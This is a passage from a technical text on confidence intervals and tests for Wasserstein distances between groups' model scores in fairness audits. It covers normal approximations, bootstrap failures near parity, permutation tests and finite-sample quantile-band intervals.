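The variance of the running totals is 0.0059. Swapping the groups gives 0.0024. Del Barrio and colleagues pool the two as σ̂² = (mσ̂_A² + nσ̂_B²)/(n + m), and their interval for the transport cost is

W_p^p ± z × √((n + m)/(nm)) × σ̂,

where W_p^p is the plug-in cost and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The product of the square root and σ̂ is the standard error given above. For the eight people it is 0.046, so the interval is 0.0075 ± 0.089. Four people per group are far too few for a large-sample method, and the result shows it: the interval reaches from −0.08 to 0.10, although a transport cost cannot be negative.

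A larger example shows the method in better conditions. Let A's scores be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and B's normal with mean 1 and the same standard deviation. Every person in A is matched with someone exactly 1 higher, so W_2² = 1. For p = 2 the slope of the price is −2 everywhere. The price is therefore −2 times the score, up to a constant, and its standard deviation is 2. By symmetry σ_B is also 2, so σ = 2. With 500 people per group, the half-width of the 95% interval is

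1.96 × √(1000/250,000) × 2 ≈ 0.25.

A typical interval for W_2² is thus about 0.75 to 1.25. Taking square roots of the endpoints gives an interval for W_2 from 0.87 to 1.12.

For p = 1, the slope of the price is always 1 or −1. If A scores higher than B at every rank, the price is the score and W_1 equals the difference between the two means, so the interval for W_1 is the textbook interval for that difference.

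### Testing against a tolerance

An auditor who wants to certify that a model is fair enough can use the same standard error in a test. The null hypothesis is the reversed one described earlier, that W_p is at least the tolerance Δ. Del Barrio and colleagues reject the null, and so declare the groups close, if

plug-in cost < Δ^p − z × (standard error),

where z is now 1.645 for a 5% test, because only small distances count as evidence. They recommend this direction because failing to reject exact parity would be a "mere sanity check", as the thesis puts it, and not evidence that the groups are alike.

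Because the test is this cautious, it can rarely certify a model from small samples. Suppose the model is perfectly fair, with both groups' scores uniform on [0, 1], and the tolerance on W_2 is 0.05, so that Δ² = 0.0025. With 100 people per group, the plug-in cost exceeds 0.0025 almost half the time. The test also subtracts 1.645 standard errors from 0.0025, which usually makes the threshold negative, so the fair model almost always fails. With 1,000 people per group, the plug-in cost averages 0.00033, and the model usually passes.

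### How the test performs in simulations

Del Barrio and colleagues simulated the shift example with a tolerance of 1. When the true shift is also 1, the null hypothesis is barely true, and a 5% test should reject it in 5% of samples. For smaller shifts, the rejection rate is the power, the probability of correctly declaring the groups close enough. The table gives the rejection rates for p = 2, each from 1,000 simulated datasets.

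| People per group | True shift 1 (should be 5%) | Shift 0.9 | Shift 0.7 | Shift 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.4% | 17% | 51% | 84% |
| 100 | 6.3% | 20% | 72% | 98% |
| 500 | 5.0% | 48% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 5.3% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

The test is well calibrated with 500 people per group and rejects somewhat too often with 50. With 100 per group, it rejects more than 5% of the time, but the excess is about the largest that chance could produce in 1,000 runs.

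In the shift example, the estimated σ is about twice the sample gap, so a sample in which the groups happen to look close also has a small standard error. This makes the test more likely to classify the groups as close, which explains the excess errors with 50 people per group. At that size, this effect alone would raise the error rate to about 8%, but the upward bias of the plug-in cost lowers it slightly.

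In a second set of simulations, B's scores are also more spread out than A's, with a normal distribution of mean 1 and standard deviation 2. The tolerance equals the true distance, which is 1.17 for p = 1, 1.41 for p = 2 and 1.61 for p = 3. Two of these tolerances are wrong in the preprint, and the thesis corrects them. With 100 people per group, the test rejected in 4.5%, 6.7% and 9.3% of samples respectively. For p = 3, the rate was still 6% with 1,000 people per group and fell to 4.9% with 2,000.

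The main reason is probably that the variance σ² is harder to estimate for larger p. Gordaliza Pastor reports the estimate's mean squared error in the shift example. With 50 people per group, the typical error in σ² was 18% of the true value for p = 1, 38% for p = 2 and 99% for p = 3. She recommends p = 1 for scores with heavy tails.

She also added simulations with uniform scores, which are closer to real probabilities. The true shift and the tolerance were both 0.5. With 100 people per group, the test rejected in 4.7% of samples for p = 1 and 7.2% for p = 2. When the true shift was one third, the test's power was at least 98.9% for every p.

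All of these tolerances are very large for an audit. A shift of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 separates the approval rates by 50 percentage points at every cut-off near the middle, and a shift of 1 in the normal example is one standard deviation. The simulations show that the method works when both the tolerance and the true distance are many times larger than the sampling noise. None of them uses a tolerance of 0.05, where an auditor would most want to use the test.

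### Repairing the Adult data

Del Barrio and colleagues applied their method to 29,825 records from the Adult data. They fitted a logistic regression that predicts whether a person earns over $50,000 from five numerical inputs: age, education, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours, and compared women's scores with men's. They then repaired the inputs in steps, moving each group's distribution a share λ of the way to the barycenter, and computed the interval for the transport cost at each step.

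Both the transport cost and the disparity in decisions shrank as the repair progressed. In the preprint, the disparate impact ratio reached the 0.8 benchmark once W_2² fell below 0.00225. The balanced error rate also approached 0.5, so the decisions became less useful for guessing a person's sex. Del Barrio and colleagues conclude that controlling the Wasserstein distance also controls disparate impact.

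The conclusion is too strong because the relation holds along one repair path for one model. In general, a small Wasserstein distance does not limit the approval gap at a given cut-off, as the earlier example with scores of 0.50 and 0.51 showed.

An auditor also cannot use the value of 0.00225 as a pass mark for small samples. With uniform scores and 100 people per group, about half of all perfectly fair models would fail because of sampling noise alone. With 10,000 per group, the noise averages 0.00003 and no longer matters. The scale of the score is also unclear, because the preprint describes the score as an estimated probability but gives a formula for the logarithm of that probability. The two scales give different distances.

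The journal version rescales the scores, which changes the transport cost below which disparate impact reaches 0.8. That threshold is now 0.16 for p = 1, 0.04 for p = 2 and 0.0125 for p = 3. All three correspond to the same degree of repair, λ = 0.625. As distances they are 0.16, 0.20 and 0.23, so a designer who sets a tolerance also has to specify p and the scale.

At λ = 0.625, the interval for disparate impact contains 1, the value for perfect parity at the model's cut-off, but the intervals for the transport costs do not contain zero. Gordaliza Pastor takes this as a sign that the repair has not gone far enough, and argues that the distance evaluates the whole dataset and not just one classification rule. The reading of the repair is fair, since a model can have equal approval rates at one cut-off and unequal ones elsewhere. The claim about the whole dataset is too broad, since the distance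 is between the scores of one logistic regression, and another model trained on the same repaired data could treat the groups differently.

The intervals also treat the scoring model as fixed, although it is a regression fitted to data. Gordaliza Pastor acknowledges that this may affect coverage and expects the effect to be limited in large samples, but does not prove this.

### Centring the interval on the true cost

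The limit theorem describes how the plug-in cost varies around its own expected value, which is higher than the true cost. An interval for the true cost is valid only if this bias becomes negligible compared with the standard error, or formally if

√n × (expected plug-in cost − true cost) → 0.

For uniform scores and p = 2, the bias is about 1/(3n), and the standard error is δ√(2/(3n)) when the groups differ by a shift of δ. The table shows the ratio of the bias to the standard error.

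| People per group | Bias in standard errors, shift 0.05 | Bias in standard errors, shift 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.82 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.06 |
| 10,000 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The condition holds in the limit for both shifts, but the bias matters for the smaller one in samples of ordinary size. If the estimate were normal and bias were the only problem, a bias of 0.82 standard errors would lower the coverage of a 95% interval to about 87%.

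Del Barrio and colleagues prove that the bias becomes negligible for p ≥ 2 under conditions on the smoothness and tails of the scores' distribution. The preprint states the result only for p > 2, which would exclude W_2. The scores need a twice differentiable distribution function and a positive density that does not change too abruptly in the tails. Three further conditions limit how much weight the density can put on sparse regions. All three hold if the regularity integral J_p is finite, but they can also hold when it is infinite, as they do for the normal distribution when p = 2. Del Barrio and colleagues call finding sharper conditions an open problem.

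The 2025 review by del Barrio and colleagues gives new conditions that cover every p > 1 and no longer require a second derivative. The density, as a function of rank, must be positive and continuous, and monotone near each end. Instead of a finite J_p, the conditions require a finite J_α for some α > 1, together with finite moments of order β × max(1, p − 1), where 1/α + 1/β = 1. A smaller α makes the condition on J_α easier to satisfy but requires higher moments. Bounded scores have finite moments of every order, so α can be arbitrarily close to 1.

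The newer conditions help with scores on the log-odds scale. If a model's probabilities are uniform on [0, 1], their log-odds follow a logistic distribution, for which J_α is finite only when α is below 2. The older conditions fail for this distribution when p = 2. The newer ones hold, for example with α = 1.5 and β = 3, because it has a finite third moment.

For p = 1, the review requires only that J_1 be finite, which holds for every bounded score, even one with gaps or ties. The bias is then negligible if the two groups' distribution functions differ at every cut-off outside a set of total length zero, which is also the condition for a normal limit. The interval for W_1 therefore requires much less of the score distribution than the interval for W_2.

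Weaker conditions make the interval valid for a wider range of score distributions when the sample is large enough, but they do not determine how large it must be. The table above is for uniform scores, which satisfy every version of the conditions.

### What goes wrong at exact parity

At exact parity, everyone is matched with someone who has the same score. For p > 1, the dual potential is therefore constant, so σ is zero. The interval assumes that the error of the plug-in cost, divided by its standard error, is approximately normal. At parity the theorem gives only zero divided by zero for this ratio, so del Barrio and colleagues assume that the two distributions differ.

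At parity, the normal approximation still gives an interval, because the estimated dual potentials are never exactly zero in a sample. For p = 2, the plug-in transport cost and its estimated standard error both shrink like 1/n. Their ratio therefore stays random however large the samples are, and it is not normally distributed, since it is always positive. For uniform scores, the ratio exceeds 1.96 so rarely that a nominal 95% interval contains zero in more than 99% of large samples. The interval is then wider than it needs to be, which is a mild failure. When an interval for such scores excludes zero, as the intervals for the repaired Adult data did, the auditor has strong evidence against parity.

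The failure can be more serious slightly away from parity, because it could lead an auditor to certify an unfair model. The estimated standard error shrinks with the sample gap, as it did in the simulations with 50 people per group. If sampling errors cancel most of a real gap, the auditor sees a small transport cost with a small standard error, and the upper end of the interval may lie below the true cost.

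The interval is symmetric around the plug-in cost, so its lower end can be negative even though the true cost cannot. For uniform scores that differ by a shift, the lower end for W_2² is negative whenever the estimated distance is below about 1.6/√n. This threshold is 0.16 with 100 people per group, 0.05 with 1,000 and 0.016 with 10,000. An auditor can replace a negative lower end with zero without losing coverage, then take square roots to get an interval for W_2. The replacement does not fix the upper end, which a tolerance test depends on.

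## Intervals from the bootstrap

The bootstrap estimates sampling error without a formula for the standard error. It treats the two samples as if they were the whole groups, draws new samples from them, and measures how much the distance varies between draws.

### How the ordinary bootstrap works

Suppose the auditor has the scores of n people in group A and m people in group B.

1. Compute the plug-in estimate, the distance between the two samples.
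2. Draw n people from A's sample at random with replacement, so that some people appear several times and others not at all. Draw m people from B's sample in the same way.
3. Compute the distance between the two resamples and subtract the plug-in estimate. The result is a resampled error.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 about 1,000 times.
5. For a 95% interval, subtract the 97.5th percentile of the resampled errors from the plug-in estimate to get the lower end, and subtract the 2.5th percentile to get the upper end.

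The last step assumes that resamples differ from the sample in the same way that the sample differs from the population. The percentile interval, a cruder version, runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resampled distances themselves.

Practitioners like the bootstrap because the same few lines of code can compute an interval for any fairness measure, including the KS distance, the signed parts of W_1 and the gap above a threshold. For smooth measures, these intervals are also valid. In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) compared the bootstrap with the delta method for the disparate impact ratio on the Adult data. The delta method gave an interval of 0.349 to 0.384, and 1,000 bootstrap replicates gave 0.349 to 0.385. They prefer the delta method because it is much faster to compute.

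### A score with two values

The bootstrap fails for the Wasserstein distance at exact parity. To see why, suppose a score can only be 0 or 1, and half of each group scores 1. W_1 is then the absolute gap between the two groups' shares of 1s, and its true value is zero. With 1,000 people per group, the signed gap between the samples is roughly normal with mean zero and standard deviation 0.022. The real error of the plug-in estimate is the absolute value of that gap, so it is never negative.

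The bootstrap draws its resamples from samples whose gap is almost never exactly zero. If the sample gap is 0.022, the resampled gaps scatter around 0.022, and about half of the resampled errors are negative.

| | Average error | Share of errors below zero | 95th percentile of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real errors | 0.018 | 0% | 0.044 |
| Resampled, sample gap 0 | 0.018 | 0% | 0.044 |
| Resampled, sample gap 0.022 | 0.004 | 48% | 0.037 |
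| Resampled, sample gap 0.045 | 0.0004 | 50% | 0.037 |

The resampled errors match the real ones only if the sample gap is zero. Larger samples don't help, because the sample gap and its standard deviation shrink at the same rate.

The percentile interval performs worst at exact parity. Resampled distances are hardly ever exactly zero in large samples, so the interval's lower end is almost always positive, and an auditor using it would find a disparity in nearly every fair model. At parity, the interval from step 5 contains zero about 94% of the time, close to the intended 95%.

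That interval fails when the groups differ only slightly. A resampled distance cannot be negative, so a resampled error cannot be lower than minus the plug-in estimate. The upper end of the interval therefore cannot exceed twice the plug-in estimate, whatever the Wasserstein distance or transport cost. If the true gap in the two-value example is 0.022, the sample gap is less than half of that in about a quarter of samples, and in those samples the interval ends below the true value. Coverage is about 72%, and nearly all the intervals that miss the true value lie below it, making the model look fairer than it is.

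### Why the limit is wrong

The absolute value has a kink at zero, which is where the trouble comes from. A function f is directionally differentiable at a point θ if the ratio

(f(θ + th) − f(θ)) / t

approaches a limit as t shrinks to zero from above, for every direction h. (The version that statisticians use, due to Hadamard, also lets h vary slightly along the way.) Ordinary differentiability requires in addition that the limit be linear in h, so that a step in the opposite direction has the opposite effect. For the absolute value at zero, the limit is |h|, which is positive in both directions.

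Sommerfeld and Munk (2016), in *Inference for empirical Wasserstein distances on finite spaces*, prove that the transport cost between distributions on finitely many values is directionally differentiable everywhere. The derivative uses the removal firm's price lists from the earlier sections. Let h_A(x) and h_B(x) be small changes in the shares of the two groups that score x. The cost then changes by approximately

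max Σ_x [φ(x)h_A(x) + ψ(x)h_B(x)],

where the maximum runs over all price lists (φ, ψ) that are optimal for the true distributions. If there is only one such list, apart from a constant added to φ and subtracted from ψ, the expression is linear and the limit is normal. If there are several, different lists give the maximum for different sampling errors, and the derivative has a kink.

At parity, the dual transport problem has many optimal solutions. Any φ whose values at x and x′ differ by at most |x − x′|^p, paired with ψ = −φ, gives an objective value of zero, which is the transport cost. Because there are many solutions, the derivative of the transport cost is nonlinear. Earlier work by Lutz Dümbgen, and by Zheng Fang and Andres Santos, had shown that resampling n observations gives the wrong limit for functions with a nonlinear derivative. Sommerfeld and Munk conclude that the ordinary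 bootstrap is inconsistent for the Wasserstein distance.

With tied scores, the kink can also occur when the groups clearly differ. In the earlier example, half of group A scores 0.2 and half 0.8, while half of group B scores 0.3 and half 0.9, so W_2² is 0.01. As in the two-value example at parity, sampling error in either direction raises the estimated cost. It rises by 0.48D if A's sample has a surplus D of low scorers compared with B's, and by 0.24D if B's sample has the surplus.

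### The limit for scores with finitely many values

For scores on a line, the limit at parity has an explicit form. Let the possible scores be x_1 < x_2 < … < x_N, and let r_j be the share of people who score x_j or less. Then

√(nm/(n + m)) × (plug-in cost) → Σ_j |B(r_j)| (x_{j+1} − x_j)^p,

where B is a Brownian bridge and j runs from 1 to N − 1. Only steps between neighbouring scores matter. Suppose A's sample has one person too many at 0.1 and one too few at 0.3. Moving that person costs 0.04 for p = 2, but moving them to 0.2 and someone else from 0.2 to 0.3 costs only 0.02.

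Ties can raise the expected W_2² at parity. With 1,000 people per group, it is about 0.0015 for a scorecard with eleven equally common scores from 0 to 1, compared with 0.00033 for continuous uniform scores. An auditor can simulate the limit without resampling by drawing Brownian bridges and evaluating them at the estimated shares. Sommerfeld and Munk tested the general version of the limit on grids of 9 to 100 points and found it a good approximation even in small samples.

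Their theorem also covers groups that differ, so it gives confidence intervals. They computed these for the 66 distances between 12 samples of gut bacteria, four from each of three people, and found that samples from the same person were significantly closer than samples from different people. The simulation is harder when the groups differ, because the direct formula was numerically unstable and they had to derive another.

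### Continuous scores and clear differences

Manole and colleagues prove that the bootstrap is consistent for the trimmed transport cost if p > 1, the groups differ and both score distributions are continuous. Earlier proofs for p = 2 also required each group's scores to fill an interval without gaps, a condition they drop. But that condition seems necessary when both groups have a gap at the same rank. If half of each group scores low and half high, with nobody in between, a chance surplus of high scorers in either group again raises the cost, even if the scores within each half are continuous.

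Manole and colleagues also simulated the bootstrap with 600 to 1,500 people per group, p = 2 and a nominal coverage of 95%. For each setting, they drew 100 datasets, resampled each one 1,000 times and trimmed 10% of the ranks at each end. Coverage was as intended for clearly different continuous distributions but far too low for a discrete pair. In that pair, about half of each group scored 2, and the rest scored 4 in one group and 5 in the other. These groups clearly differ, but their scores jump at almost the same rank, as in the example with scores of 0.2 and 0.8. Coverage was also too low for two continuous pairs whose true distance was close to zero. In one of them, both groups had the same two distant clusters, split 55% to 45% in one group and evenly in the other.

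Bootstrap consistency concerns one fixed pair of distributions as the samples grow. The sample size at which the bootstrap becomes reliable depends on how far apart the groups are, which an auditor does not know in advance.

### Resampling fewer people

One fix is to draw only k people from each group, with k much smaller than n, and multiply the resampled errors by √(k/n) to return them to the full sample's scale. In the two-value example, with 63 people drawn from each group, the resampled gap has a standard deviation of about 0.089. A sample gap of 0.022 is small by comparison, so the resamples behave almost as they would under exact parity. Sommerfeld and Munk show that this m-out-of-n bootstrap is consistent if k grows with n but k/n shrinks to zero. They leave open how to choose k, which they call a challenging question.

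Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, suggest 2√n as a rule of thumb for k, which gives 63 for a sample of 1,000 and 200 for 10,000. Their statistic measures individual fairness, not the distance between two groups. It is the largest increase in a model's average loss that an auditor can produce by moving people to similar profiles within a fixed transport budget. The increase is small if the model treats similar people alike.

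They applied it to the COMPAS data, treating defendants who differ only in race or gender as identical. For a logistic regression, the increase in the misclassification rate averaged 0.06 over 50 repetitions, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.07. This exceeded their tolerance of 0.0365, which they took from estimates of the share of prisoners who are innocent. Reweighting the training data reduced the gap between groups in the rate of positive predictions from 0.26 to 0.06 but raised the statistic to 0.15, because the reweighted model relied heavily on race.

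For a distance between groups, resampling fewer people gives the right limit at exact parity but a worse interval near parity. The table shows the coverage of 95% intervals for the two-value score with 1,000 people per group, calculated from the normal approximation to the two shares.

| True gap | Ordinary bootstrap | Resamples of 63 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 93% |
| 0.022 | 72% | 58% |
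| 0.045 | 81% | 62% |
| 0.067 | 90% | 69% |
| 0.089 | 94% | 75% |

At parity the plug-in estimate is always too high, and the repaired bootstrap corrects for this. With small resamples, a true gap of 0.045 looks much like parity, so the method wrongly makes the same correction, and the interval's upper end is at most 1.25 times the plug-in estimate. The lower end is too high in only about 2.5% of samples at every gap above zero, so it can still be used as evidence that a model is unfair. An auditor certifying a model needs the upper end, and for that purpose the repaired bootstrap is worse than the original.

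The correct scaling factor also depends on how fast the error shrinks. It is √(k/n) when the error shrinks like 1/√n, as it does for W_1 and for scores with finitely many values. For smooth scores and p = 2, the error in the transport cost at parity shrinks like 1/n, so the correct factor is k/n. With k = 63 and n = 1,000, the two factors are 0.25 and 0.063, so using √(k/n) when k/n is correct makes the resampled errors about four times too large.

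### Using the derivative

Another repair resamples n people as usual but puts the resampling errors into the derivative. In the two-value example, let e be the resampled gap minus the sample gap. The ordinary bootstrap uses |sample gap + e| − |sample gap|, while the derivative method uses |e|, which has the right distribution at parity. Sommerfeld and Munk prove that this method works for any score with finitely many values, and it doesn't require choosing a resample size. Because it uses the derivative at parity, it can only test for parity.

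Xue and colleagues describe a version that estimates the derivative numerically and does not assume parity. It adds ε times a random normal error to the sample shares, recomputes the statistic and divides the change by ε. The step ε must shrink to zero more slowly than 1/√n, and their rule of thumb is n^(−1/4), or 0.18 for 1,000 people. Resampling k people amounts to a step of about 1/√k, so this rule corresponds to resamples of √n people, half as many as under their other rule. The algorithm also discards every draw that makes a share negative. With 1,000 people and 20 equally common scores, it would discard almost nine draws in ten.

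Blurring the scores allows a bootstrap to work at parity, although the kink there remains. Goldfeld, Kato and colleagues (2022), in *Limit Distribution Theory for Smooth p-Wasserstein Distances*, study the distance between the two groups after adding independent normal noise to everyone's data. They prove that a bootstrap for this distance is consistent both at parity, where the limit is not normal, and away from it, where the limit is normal. This is compatible with the general result on bootstrap failure because they apply the bootstrap differently. The auditor has to choose the amount of noise, and the interval is for the distance between the blurred distributions. For W_1 and a single score, that distance differs from the original by an amount of the same order as the noise's standard deviation. Noise of 0.01 would be acceptable with a tolerance of 0.10 but not with one of 0.02.

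### Pooling the groups

To test for exact parity, an auditor can also combine the two samples and draw both resamples from the pool. The resamples then come from the same distribution, so the distances between them show what chance alone produces. A permutation test shuffles the group labels instead, which is equivalent to drawing from the pool without replacement. With 999 shuffles, a 5% test rejects parity if at most 50 of the 1,000 distances, including the observed one, are at least as large as the observed distance.

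There are only 70 ways to divide the scores of the eight people from the first section into two groups of four, so we can try them all. None gives a W_1 below the observed 0.075, which makes the P value 1.

Under parity, every assignment of labels is equally likely, so the test's error rate is at most 5% for any sample size, any p and any pattern of ties. Maillard and Saumard (2026), in *Concentration of the bootstrap empirical process, with applications to statistical inference*, point out that this holds for any number of shuffles. They also show that, for bounded scores, the test with W_1 reliably detects true distances of order 1/√n, the same order as the sampling error.

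The power guarantee requires conditions that control of the error rate does not. For a 5% test with 85% power, their formula requires at least about 220 shuffles. With 999 shuffles, it also requires at least 165 people in the smaller group. The constants in the W_1 bound are not explicit. The constants in their bound for the KS distance are explicit but very conservative. With 1,000 people per group and 999 shuffles, the KS bound guarantees 85% power only for distances above about 0.72. The test can surely detect much smaller differences, so the bounds are useful for seeing how power grows with sample size, but not for deciding how many people an audit needs.

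The same paper proves that the bootstrap is stable in finite samples. For W_1, the average distance between a sample and its resamples stays close to its expected value, and that value matches the expected distance between a sample and its population up to a constant factor. This supports methods that use the resampling errors directly, such as the derivative method. The result does not fix the ordinary bootstrap, which is still affected by the kink because it compares two resampled groups with two sampled groups.

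A permutation test does not give a confidence interval for the distance, because shuffling the group labels simulates only exact parity. The test can show whether a distance of zero is compatible with the data, but not whether a distance of 0.05 is.

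## Intervals that hold at every sample size

The normal approximation and the bootstrap both rely on limit theorems, from which an auditor can't determine how many people are enough. The alternative is to require at least 95% coverage at every sample size and for every pair of score distributions, including identical distributions and distributions with ties. Such intervals are wider because they have to allow for the worst case.

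The label "non-asymptotic" doesn't always mean that an interval is guaranteed to hold at every sample size. Imaizumi, Ota and Hamaguchi (2019) use it in *Hypothesis Test and Confidence Analysis with Wasserstein Distance on General Dimension* for a normal approximation whose coverage they prove only as the sample size goes to infinity.

### The simplest interval

In 1956 Aryeh Dvoretzky, Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz bounded the largest gap between a sample's distribution function F_n and the population's F, and in 1990 Pascal Massart found the best constant. With probability at least 1 − δ,

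max over x of |F_n(x) − F(x)| ≤ √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

The DKW inequality, as statisticians call it, holds for any distribution, with or without gaps and ties. For scores between 0 and 1, the W_1 distance between a sample and its population is an area over a range of length 1, so it can't exceed the largest height. By the triangle inequality, the error in the estimated W_1 between two groups is at most the sum of the two samples' distances from their own populations:

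|plug-in W_1 − true W_1| ≤ √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(2/δ)/(2m)).

Each bound fails with probability at most δ, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Setting δ = 0.025 gives a 95% interval, which is the plug-in estimate plus or minus the sum of the two bounds. The half-width is 0.54 with 30 people per group, 0.30 with 100, 0.094 with 1,000 and 0.030 with 10,000.

These intervals are long for scores that run from 0 to 1. If a model is perfectly fair and its scores are uniform, it typically takes about 4,600 people in each group for the upper end to fall below a tolerance of 0.05. Much of the length comes from using a bound on the largest gap between F_n and F to bound the average gap. With 100 uniform scores, the average gap is about 0.03 and the largest is about 0.09, while the bound is 0.148. The interval also adds the two groups' errors as if they always pushed the estimate in the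 same direction.

Jiang and colleagues prove a similar bound to show that a low disparity in a large sample carries over to new people. They measure disparity as the average W_1 distance from the groups to their barycenter, weighted by group size. For k groups, the true value exceeds the sample value by at most ε with probability 1 − δ if every group, and the sample that represents the barycenter, has at least 16k² log(2k/δ)/ε² members. For two groups, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, that means about 112,000 people per group. The simple interval reaches a half-width of 0.05 with about 3,500 per group, so the lemma is reassuring for very large samples but not much use in an audit.

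The simple interval is much wider for W_2 than for W_1. For scores between 0 and 1, W_2 can be as large as √W_1, so the best general bound on each sample's error is the square root of the DKW bound. With 1,000 people per group, the half-width rises from 0.094 for W_1 to 0.43 for W_2.

### Bands around the quantile functions

Manole and colleagues avoid this loss by applying the inequality to the quantile functions before computing any distance. For a confidence level of 1 − α, the steps are:

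1. For a group of n people, set β = √(log(4/α)/(2n)). For 95% this is 0.047 with 1,000 people.
2. At each rank u, read off the sample's scores at ranks u − β and u + β. They form a band that contains the group's true quantile function at every rank at once, with probability at least 1 − α/2.
3. At each rank, find the smallest gap L(u) and the largest gap U(u) between a score in A's band and a score in B's.
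4. Average the p-th powers of L and of U over the ranks and take p-th roots. The results are the two ends of the interval for W_p.

Suppose A's band at the median runs from 0.45 to 0.55 and B's from 0.60 to 0.69. The true medians then differ by at least 0.05 and at most 0.24. If B's band ran from 0.50 to 0.59 instead, the bands would overlap, so the smallest possible gap would be 0 and the largest 0.14.

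In symbols, let Q_A and Q_B be the sample quantile functions and β_A and β_B the two values of β. Then U(u) is the larger of

Q_A(u + β_A) − Q_B(u − β_B) and Q_B(u + β_B) − Q_A(u − β_A),

and L(u) is the largest of Q_A(u − β_A) − Q_B(u + β_B), Q_B(u − β_B) − Q_A(u + β_A) and 0.

With probability at least 1 − α, both bands hold, so the true gap at every rank lies between L and U, and so the true distance lies between the interval's endpoints. This argument doesn't use a limit or a density, or assume that the groups differ.

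If scores are known to lie between 0 and 1, the band's lower limit is 0 where u − β falls below 0, and its upper limit is 1 where u + β rises above 1. In the eight-person example, β is 0.74, so these limits make up most of the band, and the interval for W_1 runs from 0 to 0.94. An interval this wide is appropriate because data from four people per group can rule out almost no values of W_1.

The DKW band has the same width in ranks everywhere, although the share of a sample below a cut-off varies less when the true share is near 0 or 1. Manole and colleagues also use the relative Vapnik–Chervonenkis inequality to build a band that narrows towards the extremes. But its constants make it wide. With 1,000 people, it allows an error of about 0.23 in rank at the median, against 0.047 for DKW, and it is narrower than DKW only in the lowest and highest 1% of ranks. The second band rarely helped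 in their simulations.

### Trimming the tails

If scores have no known limits, as with log-odds, the band at the extreme ranks is infinitely wide, and so is the interval. Manole and colleagues therefore work with a trimmed distance, which leaves out a share δ of the ranks at each end:

W_{p,δ} = ( (1/(1 − 2δ)) ∫ |Q_A(u) − Q_B(u)|^p du )^(1/p), integrating from δ to 1 − δ.

The interval has finite length once δ exceeds β, because both ends of the band then fall on observed scores. With 95% coverage and 10% trimmed at each end, this requires at least 220 people in the smaller group.

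Trimming changes what W_1 measures. If an auditor trims a quarter of the ranks at each end of the eight-person example, W_1 falls from 0.075 to 0.05, and B's lead at the top no longer counts. A selective employer or lender cares most about the top ranks, so I would not trim the scores in a fairness audit unless they were unbounded. Scores between 0 and 1 don't need trimming.

The trimmed interval also works for comparing groups of input vectors with the sliced distance. The analyst draws N random directions, computes an interval for the data projected onto each one using α/N in place of α, and averages the p-th powers of the lower and upper ends separately. With 500 directions, the bands are about 56% wider than for a single score, regardless of the number of inputs.

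### How the length adapts

Shifting a rank by β moves the score by about β divided by the density. If the density is positive throughout the range, L and U therefore differ by an amount of order n^(−1/2) at every rank. The interval's length is then also of order n^(−1/2), whether or not the groups differ.

If the scores have a hole of width w, the band jumps there. At ranks within β of the hole, the two ends of the band lie on opposite sides of it, so U is at least w. These ranks make up a share 2β of the total and add 2βw^p to the upper end of the transport cost. At parity the other contributions are smaller, so the upper end for W_p is about w(2β)^(1/p), which is of order n^(−1/(2p)). If the groups are a fixed distance D apart, the addition is still proportional to β, but adding a small amount to D^p raises its p-th root by only an amount of the same order, so the interval's length is again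 of order n^(−1/2).

Manole and colleagues prove that, up to logarithmic factors, the trimmed interval's length is of order n^(−1/2) if the regularity integral J_p is finite for both groups or if the groups stay a fixed distance apart, and can be of order n^(−1/(2p)) otherwise. The auditor follows the same steps in every case, without needing to know which one applies.

The table shows the upper end of the untrimmed 95% interval when the two samples happen to match perfectly, which makes the lower end 0. The 0/1 scores are half zeros and half ones.

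| People per group | W_1, uniform scores | W_2, uniform scores | W_1, 0/1 scores | W_2, 0/1 scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.094 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.030 | 0.17 |

For uniform scores, the interval for W_2 is as short as the one for W_1. With 1,000 people per group, the upper end of the W_2 interval is less than a quarter of the simple bound of 0.43.

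Manole and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations with 250 to 50,000 people per group. They compared a score with two possible values to a uniformly distributed score. At parity, the interval for the two-value score shrank more slowly with sample size the higher p was, from 1 to 16, while p made almost no difference for the uniform score. With p = 2, the interval for the two-value score grew longer as the groups approached parity, and the interval for the uniform score hardly changed.

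### Why no interval can do much better

A valid interval can't be systematically shorter than the error of the best possible estimator, because any point in a short interval that usually contains the true value would be a better estimate. Manole and colleagues use this to show that the lengths of their intervals are minimax optimal up to logarithmic factors, meaning that no other valid procedure has a worst-case length of smaller order, apart from those factors.

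Their proof compares pairs of distributions that are hard to tell apart using samples but have very different distances. Suppose every score is 0 or 1. If 50% of each group scores 1, W_2 is 0. If the shares are 49% and 51%, W_2 is √0.02 ≈ 0.14. With 1,000 people per group, the gap between the sample shares has a standard deviation of 0.022, so the two cases produce very similar data. Any method with 95% coverage in both cases must therefore give an interval that contains both 0 and 0.14, and so is at least 0.14 long, in more than half of samples.

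The optimality concerns rates, not constants. An interval twice as long as necessary is still minimax optimal in this sense.

### A hybrid with the bootstrap

When the groups clearly differ and the scores are continuous, the bootstrap is consistent and usually gives a shorter interval than the band. Manole and colleagues compute the band interval first and keep it if it contains zero or if either sample contains a tie. Otherwise they report the bootstrap interval.

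They tested the hybrid in the simulations described in the previous section. For a clearly different continuous pair, the band interval sometimes still contained zero with 600 people, so the hybrid's length lay between those of the band and bootstrap intervals. With larger samples, the hybrid coincided with the bootstrap. It is designed to fall back on the band interval for tied scores and for pairs close to parity, where the bootstrap's coverage was too low. The band interval was much faster to compute because it needs no resampling. Each coverage figure comes from only 100 datasets, so its standard error is about two percentage points, which is small enough to reveal the bootstrap's failures but too large to detect small errors in coverage.

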